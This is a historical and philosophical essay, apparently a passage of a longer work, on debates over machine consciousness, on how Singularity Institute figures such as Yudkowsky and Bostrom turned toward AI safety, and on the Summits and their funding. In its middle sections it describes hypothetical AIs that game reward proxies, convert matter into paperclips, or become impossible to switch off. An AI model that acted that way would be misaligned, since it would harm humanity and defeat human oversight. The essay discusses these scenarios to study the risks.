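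Kurzweil's puzzle combined the same two lines of thought, but Chalmers worked out how each side could reply. An optimist can treat copying as a kind of splitting, in which Dave survives both in his body and in the computer. A pessimist can block the puzzle's third step by answering that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leaned toward optimism and was reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, which he would have happily chosen over staying in an increasingly slow biological body. But he would have hesitated before a procedure that destroyed his brain without replacing it gradually.

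Philosophers are divided on a closely related case. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that asked about *teletransportation*, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies. Their answers largely followed their theories of what makes someone the same person over time. Sixty-seven percent of those who favored psychological continuity chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who favored biological continuity.

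Chalmers also considered whether a superintelligence could rebuild the dead from brain scans, recordings and writings. Kurzweil had thought about something similar after his father's death. It would be difficult to say who had been rebuilt, because a reconstruction of one identical twin might equally be a reconstruction of the other. If two people's scans were exactly alike, choosing one scan over the other would hardly determine who woke up.

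Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, raises a different objection, about personal identity. In a passage reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she allows that chips might replace the conscious parts of a brain without turning anyone into a zombie, but she warns that after too many enhancements, "the person who remains may not even be you". Chalmers's argument doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns replacements that leave the brain working exactly as before, and enhancements are meant to change how it works.

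Moravec's forecast supports Schneider. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), he expected uploads to trade memories and skills so freely that in the long run they would mostly remember other people's experiences. By his own standard, a pattern that has changed that much is a different person. A defender of enhancement could reply that children also change enormously as they grow up, and few people think of that as dying. Schneider would need to say how much change is too much, which she doesn't do in the passage. But she is warning about the risk that people might pass the limit without noticing.

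### What AI companies and their critics say

The argument has moved from uploaded minds to chatbots. Google DeepMind appointed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin to a new "Philosopher" role from May 2026 that includes work on machine consciousness, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Shevlin told Fortune that evidence of sophisticated cognition in AI systems, and potentially of consciousness, was growing quite rapidly. He expects many researchers, perhaps most, to decide that AI systems will relatively soon be serious candidates for consciousness.

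This is a forecast about expert opinion, which is a weaker claim than saying that any system is conscious. Sophisticated cognition is relevant evidence for anyone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that consciousness depends on organization. The systems' statements about themselves are much poorer evidence. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so the models could produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything.

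Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is the most prominent opponent of this view in the industry. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he called the debate about whether AI can be conscious a distraction. He worried that people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights. In an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he had proposed building AI that is as useful as possible "while minimizing markers of consciousness", such as claims to suffer.

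A year later, Suleyman (2026) answered the question he had called a distraction. *A warning about ‘model welfare’* states that AIs are not conscious and that they must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. He describes them as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". Completing sequences is something the systems do, and it doesn't establish that they are hollow. Describing a brain as a network of cells passing signals to one another would not show that its owner feels nothing. Suleyman needs a further argument, such as Searle's, to show that AIs are hollow.

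He also argues that a system which believed it was conscious and had rights might be impossible to control. That may be a good reason not to build one, but it isn't evidence about what existing systems feel. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious. On November 1, 2026, he called for the immediate public disclosure of any such evidence, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026).

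His main target was Anthropic, which treats the question as open. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for its model Claude, a document it also uses in training. Suleyman quotes passages in which Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the effort to protect AI systems, describes how the company departed from normal software practice when it retired Claude Opus 3, a popular older model.

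Anthropic's caution is a policy for acting under uncertainty and is little evidence that Claude feels anything. The policy makes sense if there is a real chance that Claude has interests and protecting them has only minor drawbacks. Suleyman thinks the drawbacks are very serious, because in his view the constitution in effect trains Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights.

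His complaint about training also applies to his own proposal. A model trained to treat its consciousness as an open question will probably produce uncertain answers, and one trained never to claim feelings will probably produce denials, so either response reveals little about the model. Kurzweil expected machines to persuade people by insisting that they were conscious, but the companies that train them strongly influence such claims.

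The companies also have money at stake. *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, a post criticizing a paper by Suleyman and Microsoft colleagues, argues that the paper should have disclosed a conflict of interest, because legal protections for AI could be expensive for its developers. The point is fair, but a company could also profit if customers believe its chatbot has feelings for them.

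Better experiments alone may not settle whether machines would be conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* concludes that nobody can currently give a definitive answer, because researchers do not agree on the minimum conditions sufficient for consciousness. Until they do, they cannot agree whether to look for it in a machine's behavior, its organization or its material. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people will build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is open to dispute before anyone knows the answer.

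## Why some singularity advocates turned to safety, 2000–2006

In the autumn of 1998, Searle and Kurzweil continued an argument about conscious machines in a hotel bar. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was sitting with Searle. Kurzweil's timetable struck Joy more than the philosophy. He had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected as an inventor, said they might arrive soon. Kurzweil gave him part of the draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that the book understated the dangers.

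In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called on people to give up some kinds of research. His position in the industry made the warning news. Markoff (2000), a technology reporter, covered the essay the day that issue of Wired went on sale and called Joy "an unlikely prophet".

Joy was an outsider to the singularity movement. Within it, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly led the turn toward safety. They concluded that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone, but they still wanted somebody to build a good one.

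### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy's main argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

1. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, a nanomachine or a robot could copy itself.
2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which people can copy freely.
3. Individuals and small groups could therefore do damage that used to take a state.
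4. Defenses would probably fail or be just as dangerous. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, but Joy thought it might attack living things, as in an autoimmune disease.
5. The only realistic option is *relinquishment*, which means limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The third step matters because small risks add up when many people have the same power. If ten governments could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent. If a million people could, and each had only a one in a million chance of doing so, the yearly risk would be 63 percent.

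This reasoning fits engineered germs better than intelligent machines. Joy's main fear about robots was that they would displace people without anybody intending it. He quoted Moravec's forecast that robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book in which people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Keeping dangerous knowledge from terrorists would not prevent either outcome, because ordinary companies and their customers would bring it about.

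Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment. The United States had stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, on the grounds that rogue nations or terrorists could easily copy them, and an international convention followed in 1972. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program. Joy admitted that verification would be difficult for technologies with commercial uses, and he expected it to require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy.

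More replied in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject, though More himself got the bar conversation wrong, putting Moravec in Searle's place. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would leave the most powerful tools to the worst people. He also thought delay would be cruel, because people were already dying of diseases and old age that the new technologies might cure. He called these deaths the "serial extinction of humanity".

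That comparison leaves out the important fact that people who die of old age leave others behind to look for a cure. But More's position did not depend on the comparison. He wrote that mere survival was not enough for him, and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival. He recognized that he and Joy probably disagreed about values as well as facts.

Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against critics who thought the technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* he argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, researchers could agree not to build nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild, or make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server. He took some comfort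 from computer viruses, which also copy themselves but by his estimate did damage worth less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers.

Computer viruses are a poor test because people can repair the damage and improve their defenses before the next attack. Kurzweil's specific safeguards also dealt with copying rather than motives. He asked whether people could count on superhuman robots to remain friendly, but a rule against self-copying nanomachines would not keep the robots friendly. Max More acknowledged that his own side had to keep working on the danger of unfriendly AI.

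### An institute for building AI quickly

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. His strategy at the time was to speed up the development of machine intelligence.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a *seed AI*, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He expected a mind smarter than any human to be able to prevent such a catastrophe, so he thought delaying AI was dangerous. He was prepared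 to move the project to Australia or China to escape inconvenient laws.

He was much less worried about the AI itself because of an argument he had made in about 1997. Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed it from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, roughly as follows.

1. Perhaps nothing matters. In that case, all outcomes are equally good and no choice is better than any other.
2. That possibility therefore makes no difference to what anyone should do, so people can act as if something matters.
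3. People have argued for thousands of years about what matters, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could find the answer and would act on it.
5. Building one is therefore right. If it wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be.

The second step is sound. Suppose *p* is the probability that something matters, and that one option would then be better than another by an amount *D*. The expected difference between them is p × D + (1 − p) × 0, so the same option has the higher expected value for any *p* above zero. The mistake is in the fourth step, where Yudkowsky assumed that any mind that discovered what was right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, human lives could matter and the machine could know this and destroy them anyway, a possibility that does not cancel out.

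Bostrom had made almost the same point to Yudkowsky on the Extropian list in December 1998. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognize good and bad, but said it might not be motivated to act accordingly. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked how anyone could define "human" well enough, and said a machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He wanted to program AI to look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of them.

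Yudkowsky was wrong about motivation, but his objection to fixed definitions was good. He kept that objection after he changed his mind about the rest.

### Why intelligence does not guarantee good values

Yudkowsky wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2000 he was working full-time on how to give an AI a morality. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term *Friendly AI* for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it far surpasses them. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail as the AI improved.

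Yudkowsky also discussed a skeptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the example is alarming only because everyone who hears it knows that such behavior would be unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make such judgments, its designers might not need to compromise. But this reply addresses only half the problem, because a machine could understand those judgments perfectly without caring about them.

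At this stage Yudkowsky still saw Friendliness as a precaution, because he did not yet know whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He changed his mind some time after 2002, while writing a science-fiction story about a device that used a physical effect to force a particular outcome. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that the device led him to see that it, human intelligence and natural selection are all *optimization processes*, which steer the future into a small range of outcomes. He warned that he was unsure of the dates and the order of events.

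An optimizing machine of this kind consists mainly of a model that predicts the result of each possible action and a *utility function* that ranks those results. The machine takes the action whose predicted result ranks highest. Suppose two machines have identical models, which predict that one plan will produce ten hospitals and another a million paperclips. If one machine's utility function counts hospitals and the other's counts paperclips, they will choose different plans, although they are equally intelligent. Improving the model makes each machine better at getting what it ranks highest, but does not change the ranking.

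Yudkowsky now concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy that nothing would use. Presumably it would have done this because such tools are useful for almost any goal, and the design had no settled goal of its own.

The argument shows that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so its designers can't count on intelligence to give it good ones. It doesn't show that bad goals are likely, which depends on how hard it is to specify good goals and on whether a real machine's goals would stay as separate from its knowledge as they do in the two-part model.

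The institute's change of purpose is hard to date precisely, but it was interested in safety by June 2001, when it published *Creating Friendly AI*. An old version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the founders set out to accelerate AI and turned to risk in 2005, but that date is too late. The *Timeline* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organizations fill in such forms after the year ends, so the wording is weak evidence of what the founders wanted in July 2000.

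### Bostrom's case for haste and care

Bostrom was developing similar ideas for an academic audience. In "Existential Risks" (2002), he defined an *existential risk* as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His list of such risks included superintelligence with badly chosen goals. He argued that people cannot manage these risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the first failure. That argument is a good answer to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses.

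Bostrom also proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This is more selective than Joy's relinquishment, and it avoids More's objection that responsible people would be disarming themselves. But it requires people to know in advance which technologies are protective, and AI could be either protective or dangerous.

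In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories because its main goal is to make paperclips. In 1998 he had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine devoted to park benches, but he now treated the wrong goal as a mistake that well-meaning designers might make. He thought a machine with a truly friendly goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make achieving it less likely. He developed these ideas further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

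Bostrom still concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He argued that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence.

This argument depends on how much researchers could reduce the risk from superintelligence if they had more time. To take invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 percent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, the total would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, and waiting would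 be slightly safer.

People in the movement could agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and still disagree about whether to hurry, because they had different views of how it would get its values. Yudkowsky had once expected it to find the right values by itself, which gave him a strong reason to build it quickly. People who thought its values depended on difficult research had a reason to wait until that research was done.

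### What a friendly machine should want

By 2004, Yudkowsky's view of computing power had reversed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that Moore's law kept reducing the technical brilliance "required to wipe out the human species", because people with enough computing power could succeed by blind trial and error, and that more power did not help at all with making AI friendly. He was still in a race, but now he wanted to finish before someone else built a self-improving AI without solving the problem of its goals.

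He gave two examples of how such an AI might go wrong. An AI whose goal was to have people press a reward button when it pleased them might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. One trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. In both cases the AI scores very well on a measure that its designers meant only as a stand-in for what they wanted.

Yudkowsky began his proposal with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for what Fred would want under better conditions. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought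 faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement would not mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

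The proposal avoids the rigid definitions that Yudkowsky had objected to in 1998, because nobody has to write down the right values in advance. But it relies on a machine's account of what people would want, and people may be unable to check that account. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they might not understand some of the wishes the machine attributed to them. The proposal also doesn't explain how to make a machine adopt this goal and keep it while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky thought choosing the goal was easier than finding a design that would not wipe out humanity by default, and complained that people preferred to argue about the goal because it was more fun.

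### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought that both the hopes and the fears were misplaced. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including that computers would become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. He said many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of this.

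His main argument was that software was not improving with hardware, because programs grow along with the computers that run them and large programs break easily. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files, but his new, much faster one took all night. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. In a reply to Joy quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos made a related argument that faster machines would not necessarily become smarter, let alone begin to copy themselves.

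Joy had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same experience. His career-long struggle to make software reliable led him to think that a future full of intelligent machines would probably go worse than their admirers expected. The two men were considering different kinds of failure. A program that crashes doesn't threaten humanity, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal might. Lanier gave good reasons to expect crashes, but they don't show that software reliable enough to avoid them would do what its makers wanted.

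Lanier's forecast has also held up poorly. He doubted that computers would become superintelligent, virtuoso engineers if the previous half century of software was any guide to the next. Only 26 years later, AI systems do a great deal of software engineering. Lanier did accept that, if the scenarios had any credibility, whether software was inherently unwieldy was "the single most important question related to the future of mankind".

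Lanier also thought that talk of autonomous machines distracted people from their own responsibility. He gave the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need in order to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculate. He was more afraid that the very rich would buy near-immortality and become almost a separate species. These concerns are serious but compatible with Yudkowsky's, and Friendly AI also makes the designers responsible for what a machine does.

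Some transhumanists accepted part of the criticism. On the Extropian list, Anders Sandberg found some of Lanier's points "rather tonic" and admitted that a lot of writing on the subject was badly thought out, including some of his own.

Lanier worried less about the Singularity Institute, which was tiny, than about the beliefs of the people building the technology everyone else used. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of its money.

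## Conferences, a university and the first wealthy backers, 2006–2012

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, did more for the institute than any other Silicon Valley millionaire. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and by that December Thiel was matching other people's donations, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2006 he helped launch the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that brought the movement's ideas to investors, executives and scientists. From 2009 a separate organization, Singularity University, taught business people a more optimistic version of those ideas. At the end of 2012 the university bought the conference and the institute's name.

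### The Singularity Summits

The first Summit was a free one-day event on May 13, 2006. The organizers promised to examine a "radical and controversial scenario" (Stanford University and the Singularity Institute, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). The auditorium had about 1,800 seats, according to the online listing *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006). Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Bostrom, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky also spoke. Two doubters spoke as well, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who gave a talk called "Being good enough".

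Accounts differ on who started the Singularity Summit. MIRI, as the institute was later renamed, credits the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel on its page *Singularity Summit*. But according to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, wrote to correct a blogger who had called the institute the main force behind the event. Emerson said that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was organizing it and that the institute was only a co-sponsor. His account is the earliest, but he had a reason to emphasize Stanford's role, because the university's name made the event more respectable.

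Three days before the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers favored government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted a public movement for regulation like the ones for consumer safety and the environment, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear arms. He suggested inviting James Hughes, the sociologist who had criticized the Extropians' politics, and Hughes spoke the following year.

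| Year | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks (roboticist), Peter Norvig (Google's director of research), Peter Thiel |
| 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner (Intel's chief technology officer), John Horgan (science journalist) |
| 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram (software entrepreneur), Gary Marcus (psychologist) |
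| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg (AI researchers), James Randi (professional skeptic) |
| 2011 | New York | Peter Thiel, Max Tegmark (physicist), David Ferrucci (leader of IBM's Watson project) |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker (psychologists), Melanie Mitchell (computer scientist) |

The second Singularity Summit lasted two days and cost $50 to attend, according to *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007). MIRI says the Summits usually drew more than 800 people, and 800 people at that price would have brought in $40,000. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, puts the event's cost at $101,577, so the institute or its backers probably covered much of the bill. By 2010, sponsors and higher ticket revenue had turned the loss into a small surplus.

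The organizers gave critics a place on the program. Brooks, an MIT professor who had co-founded the robot maker iRobot, called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". He disagreed about the speed of change, since machines could change human life completely but gradually. At the same conference the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008, and in 2012 Mitchell spoke about the "barrier of meaning" that AI still faced.

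Even speakers who were friendly to the movement often rejected its label. Hassabis used the 2010 Summit to meet Thiel, who became an early investor in his company DeepMind, but he told a reporter that he was not a singularitarian and found the idea "a bit Californian". In The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, he added that AI was so far from dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could analyze the dangers properly. Max More also declined the label, because he thought the singularity relied on a single method of forecasting. Speaking at a Summit is therefore poor evidence that someone believed the movement's ideas.

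The danger of AI was one subject among many. Of the 17 sessions in 2012, only "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", by the institute's director Luke Muehlhauser, had a title that clearly referred to it. Others covered personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence. Titles are a rough guide to content, but these suggest that an executive could have spent most of the weekend hearing about other things.

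The organizers also promoted the Summit as a place to do business. In a press release for the 2009 conference in New York, the Singularity Institute (2009) invited participants to "network with strategic business leaders" and hear experts on venture capital and life extension. Thiel joined a panel of investors there. The next year's opening reception was in his San Francisco apartment.

### Thiel's donations and his reasons

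MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all. Records for individual years account for less than half of that.

Thiel's first gift matched other donors' contributions dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. *SIAI* reports that he gave another $125,000 in 2007, more than a third of the $323,000 from the three largest individual donors that year. In early 2011 the institute's staff estimated that he had given $250,000 over the previous year, according to interview notes by Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The staff put total income for that year at $500,000 to $700,000, so Thiel supplied 36 to 50 percent of it. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), its tax filing for 2014, lists a further $250,000.

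| Period | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Matching offer recorded in the *Timeline* |
| 2007 | $125,000 | The institute's tax filings, as reported in *SIAI* |
| About 2010 | About $250,000 | Staff estimate in Karnofsky's notes |
| 2014 | $250,000 | The Thiel Foundation's tax filing |
| Other years | About $902,000 | Remainder of MIRI's total |

The last row assumes that MIRI combined Thiel's personal gifts with his foundation's. If it didn't, he gave more than $1,627,000.

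These sums were small for Thiel but very large for the institute. In 2014 his foundation paid out almost $8 million in grants, and the institute received about 3 percent of it. Two anti-aging groups, the SENS Foundation and the Methuselah Foundation, together received $700,000. The institute spent only about $500,000 in 2011 and had little protection against unexpected losses. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

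Thiel's name may have helped the institute as much as his money. The blog Fight Aging! wrote in 2006 that his patronage carried great prestige among wealthy people, who respected his judgment about investments and the direction of technology. But the blogger was sympathetic, and Thiel's example did not attract many other rich donors. *SIAI* found that the institute still depended heavily on a few people in 2011.

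Thiel was clearer about why AI mattered than about why he supported this institute. In the 2007 announcement he acknowledged that AI had repeatedly disappointed people who thought it was around the corner, but said that anyone who saw nothing important happening was "living in a fantasy". This is a reason to take AI seriously whether one wants to speed it up or make it safe. An undated speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, mentions his funding of the institute's "artificial intelligence research" but not the dangers of AI.

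He discussed catastrophe more directly in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", a 2008 essay about financial markets. If the world ends, money will be worthless, so an investor who correctly predicts the end gains nothing. Investors therefore have a reason to bet on futures in which civilization survives, however unlikely those futures are. The argument does not apply to donations, because a donor who wants to go on living has good reason to pay for research that makes catastrophe less likely.

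By 2011 Thiel also worried that progress was too slow. In "The End of the Future", published that October in National Review, he argued that technology had slowed in most fields outside computing. At the Summit that month, the economist Tyler Cowen debated this "great stagnation" with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. Someone who thinks progress has stalled can still fear a badly designed superintelligence, but is likely to lose patience with people who want to delay AI.

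Thiel eventually lost patience. In a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, he recalled meeting people from the institute's circle again in about 2015 and feeling that they were no longer working very hard on AI. In his view, they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites. He gave this account eight years later, but the financial records are consistent with it. MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors, meaning it gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026.

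Thiel's foundation also supported young people who later became important to AI safety. Its 2014 filing lists fellowship payments of $25,000 to Christopher Olah, a future co-founder of Anthropic, and $29,167 to Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Olah had spoken at the 2012 Summit with other Thiel Fellows. Buterin has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times what the Thiel Foundation has given. The fellowships connect both men to Thiel's circle, but they don't establish that his money gave either of them an interest in AI.

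### What the institute could show other donors

The Summits helped the institute meet distinguished people, but not necessarily gain their support. Karnofsky told its staff that many impressive people had loose ties to the institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their two most impressive supporters.

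Karnofsky accepted the group's main argument that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that building a friendly one first would be enormously valuable. But he doubted whether this group could do anything useful. It had few achievements that outsiders could check, and he thought that people with unusual insight into intelligence ought to be able to produce some. He suggested that the group develop harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and test its abilities.

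The staff disagreed. Their mission was to make sure that friendly AI came before unfriendly AI, and publishing generally useful methods could help the wrong project. That position is consistent, but a group that keeps its best practical ideas to itself can't sell them or use them to prove its competence, so it must depend on donors who are willing to trust its judgment. The position also assumes that the group has discoveries worth hiding, which Karnofsky doubted.

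Some supporters had argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this as a *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone extracts money by promising an immense reward at very low odds. If tiny odds were enough, a donor would have no way to choose between the institute and anyone else who promised to save the world. The institute's staff agreed with him on this point and said they didn't use the argument.

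Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute in 2011 and said he would wait for more evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he later led, has since become the institute's largest donor, giving it $15.9 million.

### Singularity University

Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. It opened in 2009 at NASA Research Park, a site in Silicon Valley that NASA rents to companies and universities. It offered short courses and, despite its name, did not award degrees.

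Google was an early supporter of Singularity University. The New York Times reported in June 2010 that Google co-founder Larry Page had helped set up the university and that the company had donated more than $250,000. The Independent reported that NASA had put in money as well. By 2012 the university's corporate partners also included Cisco, General Electric, Genentech and Nokia, according to Singularity University (2012).

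Most of the university's students paid high fees. In 2010, according to The New York Times, a ten-week summer course for about 80 students cost $25,000 per person, and a nine-day course for executives cost $15,000. The newspaper described one executive course with about 40 participants. If all of them paid full price, the course brought in about $600,000, more than the Singularity Institute spent in a year.

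The university taught the singularity as a set of opportunities. Rob Nail, its chief executive, described its mission as making leaders aware of the "disruptive implications and opportunities of accelerating technologies". Artificial intelligence shared a track with robotics, and other tracks included medicine, energy, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The course was useful to executives whether or not a singularity came, because a company can benefit from knowing that the price of computing or DNA sequencing is falling quickly.

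Michael Vassar presented the future very differently at the 2010 Summit. He told The Independent that "you and everyone you love" would either die at the hands of robots or live forever. Executives could do little with that information, because preventing those deaths required research that might take decades and that no company could sell, and people would live forever only if the research succeeded.

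At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky set out three meanings of "singularity". Singularity University mostly taught one of them, accelerating change, while the institute was mainly concerned with another, the intelligence explosion. People who accept Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns can use it to predict dates for a business plan, but those who expect an intelligence explosion have to worry about what happens if it comes early.

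This was partly a difference of emphasis. Kurzweil had written about the dangers of self-copying machines since 2000, and the institute hoped for a very good future as well as fearing a very bad one. But customers influence what an organization teaches, and companies had more reason to pay for courses about new markets than about human extinction.

### Kurzweil at Google

On December 14, 2012, Kurzweil announced that he was joining Google as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language processing. He had just published *How to Create a Mind*, a book about how the brain recognizes patterns, and had given a talk with the same title at the Summit that October. He later said that he had asked Page for money to start a company based on the book, and that Page persuaded him to do the work inside Google. In 2014 he told The Guardian that his one-sentence job description was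 to help bring natural language understanding to Google.

Google had an ordinary reason to hire Kurzweil, who had worked since the 1970s on machines that recognize printed text and speech, because language was central to its search business. The appointment also shows that Page, who had already helped Kurzweil's university, thought highly of him. It is often taken as a sign that Google had adopted Kurzweil's view of the future, but these other reasons could explain it. Kurzweil was one of many directors of engineering at Google, so the title did not put him in charge of the company's AI research. His team later contributed to Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails.

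### The sale of the name

Eight days before Kurzweil's announcement, Singularity University said it had acquired the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The university wanted to expand the conference and organize it around the subjects it already taught. Muehlhauser, speaking for the institute, said the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began studying self-improving AI. He planned to spend the proceeds on technical research and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

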